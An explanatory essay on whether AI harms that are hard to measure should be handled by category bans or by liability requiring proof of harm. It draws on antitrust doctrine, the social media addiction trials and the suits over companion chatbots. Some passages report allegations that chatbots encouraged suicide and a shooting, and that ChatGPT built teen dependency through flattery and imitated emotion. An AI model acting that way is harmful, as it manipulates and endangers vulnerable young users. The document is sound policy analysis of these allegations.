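# Banning a class of AI uses or requiring proof of harm: how each rule works when the harm is hard to measure

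## Two kinds of rule and the problem that divides them

A government that wants to prevent harm from a technology can write the law in two ways. A category ban forbids a defined class of product, feature or use, and the enforcing authority never has to ask whether a given instance hurt anyone. A demonstrated-harm rule leaves the class legal, and conduct becomes unlawful or costs the firm money only once somebody proves harm or likely harm. Both forms are much older than computers, and most legal systems use both. Artificial intelligence has made the choice between them matter more because some of the injuries people fear from it are mental, slow to appear and hard to trace to a single product. One example is companion chatbots, AI systems that hold continuing, humanlike conversations and can serve a user's social or emotional needs. New York and California have both passed laws about them.

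Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl talks to a companion chatbot every evening, usually in bed, for an hour or more. The chatbot remembers her day and asks about it. Over one winter she sees less of her friends and sleeps badly, and her parents complain to a regulator.

Suppose the law bans offering companion chatbots to anyone under eighteen, and a girl uses one. The regulator needs to know whether the product meets the statutory definition, whether the company offered it to her, and how old she is. Lawyers may dispute the definition, since statutes draw it differently, but the rest is mostly a matter of checking records. Because the offer itself breaks the law, the regulator could have acted before she opened the app. It doesn't need evidence about her sleep or friendships, and showing that she became happier while using the chatbot would not help the company.

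Suppose instead that the law leaves the product legal and penalizes only proven harm, and that a girl sleeps badly and loses friends during a winter of evenings with a chatbot. The regulator must show that her troubles count as an injury in law, that using a chatbot can cause such an injury, and that it did so in her case. She may have turned to the chatbot because she was already lonely. Ruling that out would require records of how she was before she started, which probably nobody kept, and showing that chatbots can cause the injury at all would require studies of many other children, which may take years.

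If those answers never come, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof, because that side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a demonstrated-harm rule, the regulator or the family usually has to prove injury, and if they cannot, the chatbot stays on sale. Under a category ban, the regulator must still prove that the product falls within the class and that the company offered it to a child, but does not have to prove injury.

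Files are likely to be inconclusive where the harm is diffuse, meaning small or rare for each person, spread over many people, and often slow to appear. If a chatbot made a million children sleep a little less and made one in ten thousand of them seriously ill, the hundred ill children would be scattered among the many teenagers who fall ill anyway, and each family would see only its own child. A legislature unwilling to wait for the pattern to emerge can pass a precautionary ban, which is a category ban that takes effect before anyone has settled the evidence of harm.

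### Fixed in advance or settled case by case

Lawyers have older terms for part of this difference. A rule, in their narrow sense, fixes its content in advance, while a standard leaves the content to whoever judges the case. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, explains rules with the speed limit: where the limit is 65 miles per hour, a driver who goes faster has broken the law, and nothing else about the journey matters. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and a court applying it would consider the rain, the traffic and the state of the road. Similarly, "do not offer companion chatbots to anyone under eighteen" is a rule, while "do not expose minors to unreasonable risk" is a standard. A company might not be able to tell from the standard's wording alone whether its product is legal.

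In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) points out that rules typically take more work to create, because the lawmaker has to decide beforehand what they require, while standards take more work to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for judges assessing that behavior afterward. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it. Kaplow warns against confusing the difference between rules and standards with a difference in simplicity. A rule can have fifty pages of definitions and exceptions, as long as its content is set before anyone acts. This matters for AI because a ban that fits in a headline may need a long definition.

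When the law steps in is a separate question from whether it uses a rule or a standard. Police enforce a speed limit whether or not anybody crashes, while a suit for damages begins only after a crash. Rules are often enforced before harm and standards after it, but not always. An officer who stops a careless driver before any accident applies a standard early, and a workers' compensation schedule that pays a set sum for a lost finger applies a rule after the injury. A category ban, like a speed limit, is a rule enforced before harm occurs. Harm-based liability, the form of demonstrated-harm rule in which an injured person or a public authority sues after the event, usually applies a standard afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) traced the choice between suing later and regulating earlier to four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the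 injurer could pay in full, whether anyone would actually sue, and what the system costs to run. Diffuse harm weakens the case for liability on at least the third factor, since people rarely sue over an injury that is small or that they have never connected to its cause.

### The per se rule

American courts have spent more than a century deciding when antitrust law, the law against cartels and monopolies, may replace an inquiry into harm with a flat prohibition. The Sherman Act of 1890 on its face outlaws every contract in restraint of trade, but courts have long read it to cover only unreasonable restraints. They ordinarily apply the "rule of reason", which is a standard in the vocabulary above, and weigh the business, the history of the practice, its purpose and its effect on competition. The exception is the per se rule, which treats a type of conduct as unlawful without inquiry into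 its effects in the case.

The classic account of the exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. United States* (1958). Congress had granted the railroad's predecessor about forty million acres to help it build a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. When the railroad later sold or leased the land, it often required the new occupant to ship whatever the land produced on the railroad's own line, provided its rates matched those of competitors. The Court treated this requirement as tying, the sale of one thing on condition that the buyer also takes another, and upheld a judgment entered against the railroad without a trial. It held that certain practices are illegal "without elaborate inquiry as to the precise harm they have caused". The Court reasoned that such a rule gives businesses certainty and spares courts a huge economic investigation into an entire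 industry, which often leads nowhere.

The railroad had argued that its clauses were full of exceptions and that it enforced them leniently. The Court wondered why it had then worked so hard to obtain them. But tying was unlawful per se only if the seller had real economic power over the first product and the trade affected was more than trivial. If one grocer among a dozen refused to sell flour without sugar, that would hardly restrain trade. A court may therefore have to make some of the inquiry that a per se rule removes when it decides who belongs to the class.

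The U.S. Supreme Court showed how much error it would tolerate in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982). About 1,750 doctors, some 70 percent of the practitioners in Maricopa County, belonged to a foundation whose members voted on the maximum fees they would accept from patients on approved insurance plans. Arizona argued that regularly raising these maximums propped up doctors' charges. The foundation, and a similar one in Pima County, answered that the caps had saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. Because of the stage the case had reached, the Court had to assume that the doctors were right on every disputed fact, but it still ruled against them, four to three.

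The Court reasoned that litigation over the effect of a business practice is long and complex, that judges often lack the expertise to settle it with confidence, and that the answer in one case gives little guidance for the next. So once experience with a kind of restraint lets the Court predict confidently that a full inquiry would condemn it, the Court presumes that result and allows no rebuttal. It conceded that the match between presumption and reality is "imperfect", and that it had tolerated striking down some agreements that a full inquiry might have cleared, because it considered such exceptions too rare or too unimportant to justify the expense of finding them. A rule that reaches harmless uses is usually called over-inclusive, and here the Court knowingly accepted that fault.

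A per se rule can also be wrong about the whole class. In *Dr. Miles* (1911), the Court made it illegal per se for a manufacturer to agree with its dealers on minimum resale prices. Nearly a century later, a Texas shop, Kay's Kloset, sued the leather goods maker Leegin under that rule. Leegin had stopped supplying the shop after it marked down Leegin's whole line by 20 percent. The trial judge, bound by the old rule, refused to hear Leegin's economist on how the pricing policy might help competition, and the final judgment against Leegin was just under $4 million.

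In *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to overrule *Dr. Miles*, a 96-year-old precedent, and return minimum resale price agreements to the rule of reason. A minimum price can shelter a cartel, but it can also pay for showrooms and trained staff that discounters would otherwise exploit for free. The majority therefore could not say that the practice always or almost always harms competition, as a per se rule requires. The retailer argued that a flat rule is cheaper to administer. The majority replied that such savings are never enough by themselves, because a ban that catches useful conduct adds its own costs. It also said that the 1911 Court had relied on a treatise from 1628 and had said little about why a manufacturer might want such agreements.

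*Northern Pacific* had justified the per se rule by the harmfulness of certain practices and their lack of any redeeming virtue. *Maricopa* and *Leegin* also make a new per se rule depend on experience, and *Maricopa* specifies that this means experience with the type of restraint, not with the industry. The doctors in that case had pointed out that judges knew little about health care. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it knew price fixing, and that one rule on price fixing governs every industry. In a footnote, it distinguished this answer from the principle that courts need considerable experience with a type of restraint before they adopt a new per se rule against it.

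That distinction is also useful for chatbots. A company that lets its chatbot tell a child that it is a real person is arguably practicing an old kind of deception in a new industry, and regulators know a good deal about companies that deceive children for profit. A simulated friendship that continues every night for three years is harder to compare with earlier practices. The kind of record that antitrust courts require does not yet exist for it, so a ban would have to rest on something else, such as analogy with older products, tests of the system before release, early data from users, or a moral judgment that some uses are wrong whatever their measured effects. None of these fully replaces that record. An analogy may be a bad one, and a test before release can show what a chatbot will say but not how a year of using it affects a fourteen-year-old. Early data arrive only after children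 have started using the product.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate the probability or size of the bad outcome, and that calling this "risk" misdescribes it. If that holds for companion chatbots, the confident prediction on which *Maricopa* relies is not yet possible, and a ban on them would be precautionary. A legislature may still pass one, because the demand for experience is a limit that judges set for themselves when they make per se rules. But *Dr. Miles* shows that a rule based on an early guess can stay in force for decades.

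### Capability, use and outcome

Whoever drafts a ban must also decide exactly what to forbid. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, sort prohibitions by their target. A capability ban restricts what a system can do, however anyone uses it. For example, the New South Wales government's assessment framework for its agencies' AI sets limits on self-replication. A use ban covers a particular application or setting. The European Union's AI Act, for example, forbids AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An outcome ban forbids a harmful result, whatever the design or intent behind it. An example would be a law that fined a developer whenever its system drove a user to serious self-harm.

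When an authority can act depends largely on whether a rule prohibits a capability, a use or an outcome. Evaluators can test for a capability before release, but an authority can punish a forbidden use only after someone engages in it, and a forbidden outcome only after the damage has occurred. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, counting guidance and draft bills along with binding law, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. They conclude that enforcement "waits on harm". That is right for outcomes but overstated for uses, because an authority can act on the first day a company offers a banned chatbot to children, before any child is worse off. Someone does have to notice the offer, and 56 percent of the prohibitions don't specify who that would be.

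An outcome ban is therefore a demonstrated-harm rule, even if it is called a ban, because the authority must prove the result. The EU's list of prohibited practices mixes the two kinds of rule. It includes manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, which seems to cover the girl of fourteen. But both entries apply only where the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", so a regulator who invoked them would still have to examine the effects on her sleep and friendships.

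Supporters and opponents of a ban on companion chatbots for children can agree that the evidence is incomplete and still disagree about what to do in the meantime. Those who want the ban fear a harm that nobody will prove in time. If a study follows fourteen-year-olds into adulthood, its results arrive after the product has changed and the company may have closed, and no single family can show what happened to its own child. To them, requiring proof in practice means allowing the product. Those who would wait fear losing something good because of a worry that may prove unfounded. A shy or isolated teenager might get real comfort from such a system, or use it to rehearse a conversation she dreads. The loss of that benefit under a ban is as hard to see as a diffuse harm, since nobody sues over help they never received. They add that a ban prevents the experience that could show the fear to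 be mistaken. Those who would wait need to explain how proof of a diffuse harm would emerge and who would look for it. Those who want the ban need to say which unproven fears would not justify one, since almost any new medium for children could raise such fears.

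## How harm-based liability works and where proof fails

American law leaves much of the search for proof to people who sue. Suppose the parents of the fourteen-year-old who spends her evenings with a chatbot sue the company instead of going to a regulator. They would probably hire a lawyer who works for a share of any award, and the lawyer would probably plead negligence, the law of carelessness. The parents would have to prove that the company owed their daughter a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, that its failure injured her, and what the injury is worth in money. The usual standard in a civil case is "more likely than not", a probability above one half, and they would have to meet it on every point.

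### The elements of a claim

The first element is duty, which a judge usually decides as a question of law. The decision depends heavily on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

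The plaintiff must then show what the company did wrong. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff argues that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. In a product liability claim, the maker can lose even after taking great care if the product's design was defective. Product liability can also shift part of the burden of proof to the maker. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Technology companies therefore tend to argue that an app is a service, not a product. Under either theory, a plaintiff may also claim that the company failed to warn its users.

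Causation has two parts. General causation is whether a product can cause a type of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's injury. Proof of specific causation can fail even when everyone accepts general causation. Suppose again that a million children use a chatbot, which makes 100 of them seriously ill, and that another 1,900 would have fallen ill anyway. Without other evidence, the chance that the chatbot caused the illness of any one of these 2,000 children is 100 in 2,000, or 5 percent.

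In general, if a share *p* of people fall ill without the product and a larger share *q* fall ill with it, the probability that the product caused a given user's illness is (*q* − *p*)/*q*. This exceeds one half only when *q* is more than twice *p*. The formula assumes that the product adds cases rather than hastening cases that would have occurred anyway. A federal appeals court applied the doubling threshold in 1995, when it rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. A family can prove causation without meeting this threshold if it has evidence about its own child, such as school and medical records from before the child started using the chatbot. A family that has only the statistics loses, even if its child is one of the 100 whom the chatbot harmed.

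The injury must also be of a kind that courts recognize. Diagnosed depression qualifies, but months of bad sleep and fewer friends may not, because courts have long been wary of claims for distress without a physical injury or a diagnosis. Finally, the jury sets damages, which can include compensatory damages to cover the loss and punitive damages to punish the defendant. To win punitive damages in California, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for the rest of the case.

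### Which experts a jury may hear

Jurors usually can't work out for themselves whether an app can cause depression, so causation depends on expert witnesses, and a judge decides beforehand which of them may testify. Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Its current text, reproduced in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the advisory committee's reporter, describes the committee's six years of work on the amendment behind this wording. California judges apply a similar test, excluding speculation and leaps of logic, but they may not choose between competing experts.

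Excluding expert testimony can end a case before trial. In 2025 Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court to exclude all eleven of the general causation experts offered by young users and their parents. Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* reported that the companies' lawyers thought exclusion could end hundreds of claims.

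The ruling, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), relies on two earlier California appeals court decisions. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed his father's fatal lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. His expert estimated that such exposure would produce between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, but could not cite a study linking diesel exhaust to that particular cancer. The trial judge excluded the opinion, and the appeals court reversed that decision. It held that an expert may draw a conclusion that no published study has reached, and that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose the chance to have their case heard because the medical literature is unfinished. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), the appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who relied on a single clinical trial of a diabetes drug, in which hospital admissions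 for heart failure had risen unexpectedly. The trial's investigators had warned that the result might be a false positive. The expert admitted that it could be chance, and he ignored the other human studies, which had found no link.

*Garner* would help the first families who sue over a new kind of chatbot, because their experts will have few studies to cite. If those studies conflict and an expert relies on only one, *Onglyza* would hurt the families' case.

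Judge Kuhl let ten of the eleven testify but barred them from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). She also asked whether users could describe their own distress without an expert, and how to draw the line between those who had seen a doctor about it and those who had not. Defense counsel told her that allowing lay testimony on medical causation would be reversible error.

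Federal courts have had the same argument over similar evidence. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) criticizes the federal judge in the social media cases for admitting much of the plaintiffs' testimony. It argues that the judge left to the jury questions of reliability that Rule 702 assigns to the court, and it contrasts this with two other recent cases in which judges excluded experts after close scrutiny. The firm's lawyers write to advise defendants, and Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that a judge in the same litigation also excluded key defense opinions. Still, the contrast is fair, because a family whose evidence gets it to trial before one judge can lose its case before another who excludes that evidence.

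### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first social media addiction case to reach an American jury concerned a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, identified in court papers as K.G.M. and called Kaley by her lawyers. She testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine or eleven, depending on the press account. As a child, she said, she was on social media "all day long". She used to check her likes in the school bathroom, withdrew from friends and family, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing fixation on flaws in one's appearance. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before trial for undisclosed sums.

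Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online companies from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers had to base her claim on design features: endless feeds, videos that start by themselves, notifications and beauty filters. The jurors were told to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

Over five weeks the jury heard therapists, engineers, K.G.M. herself and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the internal Meta documents that her side put in evidence. One memo on winning over teenagers included the line "we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that eleven-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Meta's minimum age was thirteen. The defense also had considerable evidence.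 K.G.M.'s medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her troubles. According to YouTube's data, she averaged about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its short-video feed.

Under California law, she had to prove that the defendant's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. The state's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. The apps did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one, which an attorney analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026) notes is easy to overlook. For someone whose distress had several sources, this test is much easier to meet than one requiring a single cause. Meta's argument about her home life could therefore succeed only if it persuaded the jury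 that the apps had contributed almost nothing.

On March 25, 2026, after more than forty hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable both for negligent design or operation of their platforms and for failure to warn. On the signed form for Meta, Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jury marked "yes" to whether Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It also marked "yes" to the other five questions, which concern failure to warn and end with another question about substantial factor. The answers in the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) are the same. Press accounts of the verdict disagree, and Chakraborty's *Jury Verdict* incorrectly reports that the jury cleared both companies of negligent design and found only a failure to warn.

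The same ten of the twelve jurors agreed on every claim, and nine were needed (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The jury set K.G.M.'s compensatory damages at $3 million and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. On a separate form, it found clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud (*Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*). It then awarded $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's total share was $4.2 million, equal to about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

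Judge Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found the evidence sufficient to support a finding that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor, according to a passage K.G.M.'s lawyers quote in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to Huamani's *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (2026). The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* predicts they will argue that the claim was about content, and that the inference from design features to her injuries was too weak to support liability. If the second argument succeeds, it could undo much of what the verdict seemed to settle about proof.

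One verdict gives other courts little evidence of general causation. Ten jurors concluded that two apps contributed to one woman's illness, based largely on evidence about her. About 2,000 related suits were pending at the time. Trial judges have also continued to admit evidence of other causes. In April, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026), Judge Kuhl refused to exclude such evidence, which included sexual assault. A family that sues over a child's state of mind can expect the defense to examine other events in the child's life.

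### States as plaintiffs

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had sued Meta for violating its consumer protection law by misleading consumers about how safe Instagram and Facebook were for young people. A state that sues for deception must prove that the company said something misleading, which it can often do from the company's own files, but it doesn't have to show how the product affected any particular child. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) attributes the combined $942 million to this legal approach.

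A much larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to hook children, hidden the risks and collected data on children under thirteen without their parents' consent. Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial first. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, so JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) and other reports give a total of $18 billion.

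Meta is certain to pay about $12 billion of the main sum, spread over ten years. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that the other $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal needed the federal judge's approval. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes to the product, which include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a default block from midnight to six in the morning. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also stop showing minors the number of likes, drop filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, improve its age assurance and accept an independent auditor.

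Fortune (2026) published a law scholar's critique with a headline describing the deal as a 1 percent tax. That is roughly right, since $17.1 billion over ten years is $1.71 billion a year, or 0.85 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The money alone would be unlikely to change how Meta designs its apps, so much of the deal's effect depends on the product terms and the auditor.

The states' settlement does not affect the claims of school districts and individuals. The first federal suit by a school district settled in May, before trial, and the next, by the Tucson Unified School District, was due to go to trial in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

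### The chatbot cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion service Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at fourteen after months of conversation with one of the service's characters. To win, she had to prove that the app was a defective or carelessly made product and that the defect, rather than the ideas a character expressed, caused his death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. No jury decided whether a defect caused the death, because in January 2026 the parties, together with families in several other states, agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

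Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, when he was sixteen. His parents sued in San Francisco that August, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, and say that ChatGPT had become his confidant and had encouraged him. They must show that the product's design, or the lack of a warning, was a substantial factor in his death. OpenAI denies this. It says that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the company's terms. These arguments concern specific causation and the user's own fault. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* sides with the company on fault, arguing that a user who repeatedly and deliberately defeats meaningful safeguards should bear part of the responsibility. Families in such cases face a further obstacle because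 courts traditionally held that suicide breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it.

Suits over chatbots have an advantage that K.G.M. lacked, because a chatbot keeps a transcript and a jury can read what the system wrote to a child and when. Section 230 also applies less clearly when the company's own model wrote the words. California courts have since gathered many suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October 2026, one of them over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

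Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, using shared counsel and complaints with long identical passages. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI deceived parents and others by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The states also say that the company collected children's data without proper consent and built dependency through flattery and imitated emotion. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and orders to change the product. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The suits were still at an early stage that autumn.

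On the main charge, the states can follow New Mexico's approach. They have to prove that OpenAI made misleading claims about safety, which requires evidence that the product was risky and that the company had reason to know. They do not have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death. This approach works only against companies that have made claims about safety. A company that advertised a companion chatbot to teenagers with a frank warning about dependence would be much harder to hold liable.

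### Unfairness and concrete harm

Federal law can apply even when a company made no promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. Since 1994, its statute has treated a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC must prove all three conditions. It can act before anyone is hurt, because likely injury is enough, but it still needs evidence about harm, so this is a demonstrated-harm rule.

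In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the Federal Trade Commission accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. It applied that idea to Amazon, which had billed parents for in-app purchases their children made without permission. Few parents would have sued over a few dollars, but in 2016 a federal judge found Amazon liable. Small financial losses can be added together in a way that lost sleep cannot, and the agency also said in the statement that emotional impact and other subjective harms would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A case about companion chatbots would therefore be stronger if it relied mainly on injuries doctors can diagnose or costs to families, rather than on loneliness.

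The company and the FTC would also dispute the other two conditions. The company would say that parents can avoid the injury by using the controls it provides, and the FTC would answer that most parents cannot supervise a fourteen-year-old who has a phone in bed. The company would then list the benefits, including comfort to isolated teenagers, and the FTC would have to show that they are outweighed by an injury it had barely managed to measure. Even if the FTC won, it generally could not fine the company for a first unfair practice and could only order it to stop.

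Private plaintiffs in federal court must also show that the violation concretely harmed them. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez discovered his flag when a car dealer refused to sell to him. The bureau had sent misleading reports on 1,853 members of the class to other businesses, but had not sent out the false alerts on the remaining 6,332. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the first group could recover damages for the false alert, summarizing the rule as "No concrete harm, no standing". Congress can create a legal right, but people cannot sue in federal court over a breach that has not harmed them, and a risk that never came true does not support damages.

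This ruling limits suits over diffuse harm. Most children who use a risky chatbot will be like the 6,332, exposed to a risk but so far unhurt, and they cannot sue for damages in federal court over the exposure alone. The Court left open whether distress at knowing of such a risk could be enough. The ruling does not bind state courts, which apply their own rules on who may sue.

### Losses that never become cases

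The chatbot suits by families concern deaths and grave illness, partly because lawsuits are expensive. A lawyer who works for a share of the award has to pay experts on psychiatry and software design before receiving any money, and will rarely do so for a girl who slept badly one winter. A thousand such girls could not easily sue as one class either, since each would have her own history and would need her own proof of specific causation. The proposed class action against OpenAI in October 2026 was about children's data, an injury that is much the same for every child. A regulator can therefore learn about the worst outcomes from the cases that reach court, but almost nothing about the common mild ones, even if the mild ones do more harm in total.

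Delay is another weakness of harm-based liability. K.G.M. first used YouTube at six and won her verdict at twenty, and the appeal is still to come. Newspapers reported on Meta's internal research in 2021, the states sued in 2023, and the settlement followed in 2026. A child who was eleven at the time of the reports was sixteen by the settlement. Companion chatbots change faster than Instagram did, and by the time a jury rules on one, its maker may have replaced the model several times.

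Settlements can also prevent proof of harm in one case from helping later plaintiffs. When TikTok and Snap settled with K.G.M., and when the Garcia family settled with Character.AI and Google, the terms stayed private and no court ruled on causation, so the next family had to start again. The defendants in the federal school-district litigation chose which case would go first, then settled it too. A company facing many claims has good reason to pay most to settle the cases it is most likely to lose, which leaves courts to set precedent in the weaker ones.

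Sometimes the company can't pay damages. Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against the debtor, and people with injury claims are generally paid after lenders who hold collateral. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. That would cover about five awards the size of K.G.M.'s if the company had no other debts. The company said in its December announcement of the auction that the service will keep running under the buyer, which will receive user data but not the accounts and data of users under 18. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of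 users' chats, TechSpot reported in November.

Bankruptcy judges can approve the sale of a bankrupt company's product free of most old claims, so the product can stay in use after the company liable for it is gone. The Garcia family also sued Google, which had far more money than the developer, but a family suing a small developer with no such partner may be unable to collect anything. A company that expects to be insolvent before claims arrive also has little reason to spend money on preventing harm.

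### The case for waiting for trial

Defenders of liability have a strong argument that lawsuits bring out the evidence critics say is missing. Once a case survives the early motions, the company must hand over its internal records. No outside researcher could have obtained Meta's memo about tweens or its figures on eleven-year-olds, and without such records the jury would have had a harder time finding that Meta knew or should have known of the danger. A ban adopted at the start would probably have left those documents in the company's files.

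Liability has also led to product changes. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the Meta settlement as a fast track to a teen-safety framework that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require. Meta agreed to limits that might have faced years of free-speech challenges if lawmakers had tried to impose them. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal is also a warning to AI developers that they will not have five to seven years to work out how to treat children.

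The reply works best for a company like Meta, which is large and rich, has a long paper trail, and is being pursued by most of the country's attorneys general. Even in Meta's case, it has gaps. King pointed out that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, although endless feeds were central to K.G.M.'s case. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents may never see whether the limits work.

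The states sued under a demonstrated-harm rule, but the deal gave them category bans on particular design features. Its two-hour default, midnight block and ban on visible like counts apply to every user under 18, including the many whom Instagram never harmed, and nobody has to prove injury to enforce them. These limits bind only one company, and Meta seems to have seen that weakness. Within hours it published a letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, arguing that the protections would work only if its rivals had them too.

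## Why slow psychological harm is hard to measure

The states that settled with Meta never had to show how much harm Instagram does to children overall, and K.G.M. had to show only what it did to her. A legislature considering whether to keep companion chatbots away from minors wants to know how much harm the chatbots do to children in general. To find out, researchers have to establish what children used and for how long, detect a change in their mental state, compare them with similar children who did not use the product, and wait long enough for any harm to appear. The companies hold most of the records that would help. An error at any step can hide a real injury, and some errors can make an injury appear where there is none.

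### What children use and who reports it

Most people who confide in an AI system seem to use a general assistant, not a product sold as a companion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68 percent had turned to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and 5 percent to systems designed for companionship. Teenagers also favor general assistants. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a research synthesis, puts ChatGPT first at 59 percent, followed by Google's Gemini at 23 percent and Meta AI at 20 percent.

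A survey that asks only about companion apps will miss much of the exposure. One that asks about "AI chatbots" will group a girl who confides in a chatbot every night with her brother who uses one for chemistry homework, and the two uses seem to go with different outcomes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on adolescents and found the clearest links with poor mental health where people used AI to meet social or emotional needs. Using it to learn or look things up was generally either unrelated to poor mental health or associated with better mental health.

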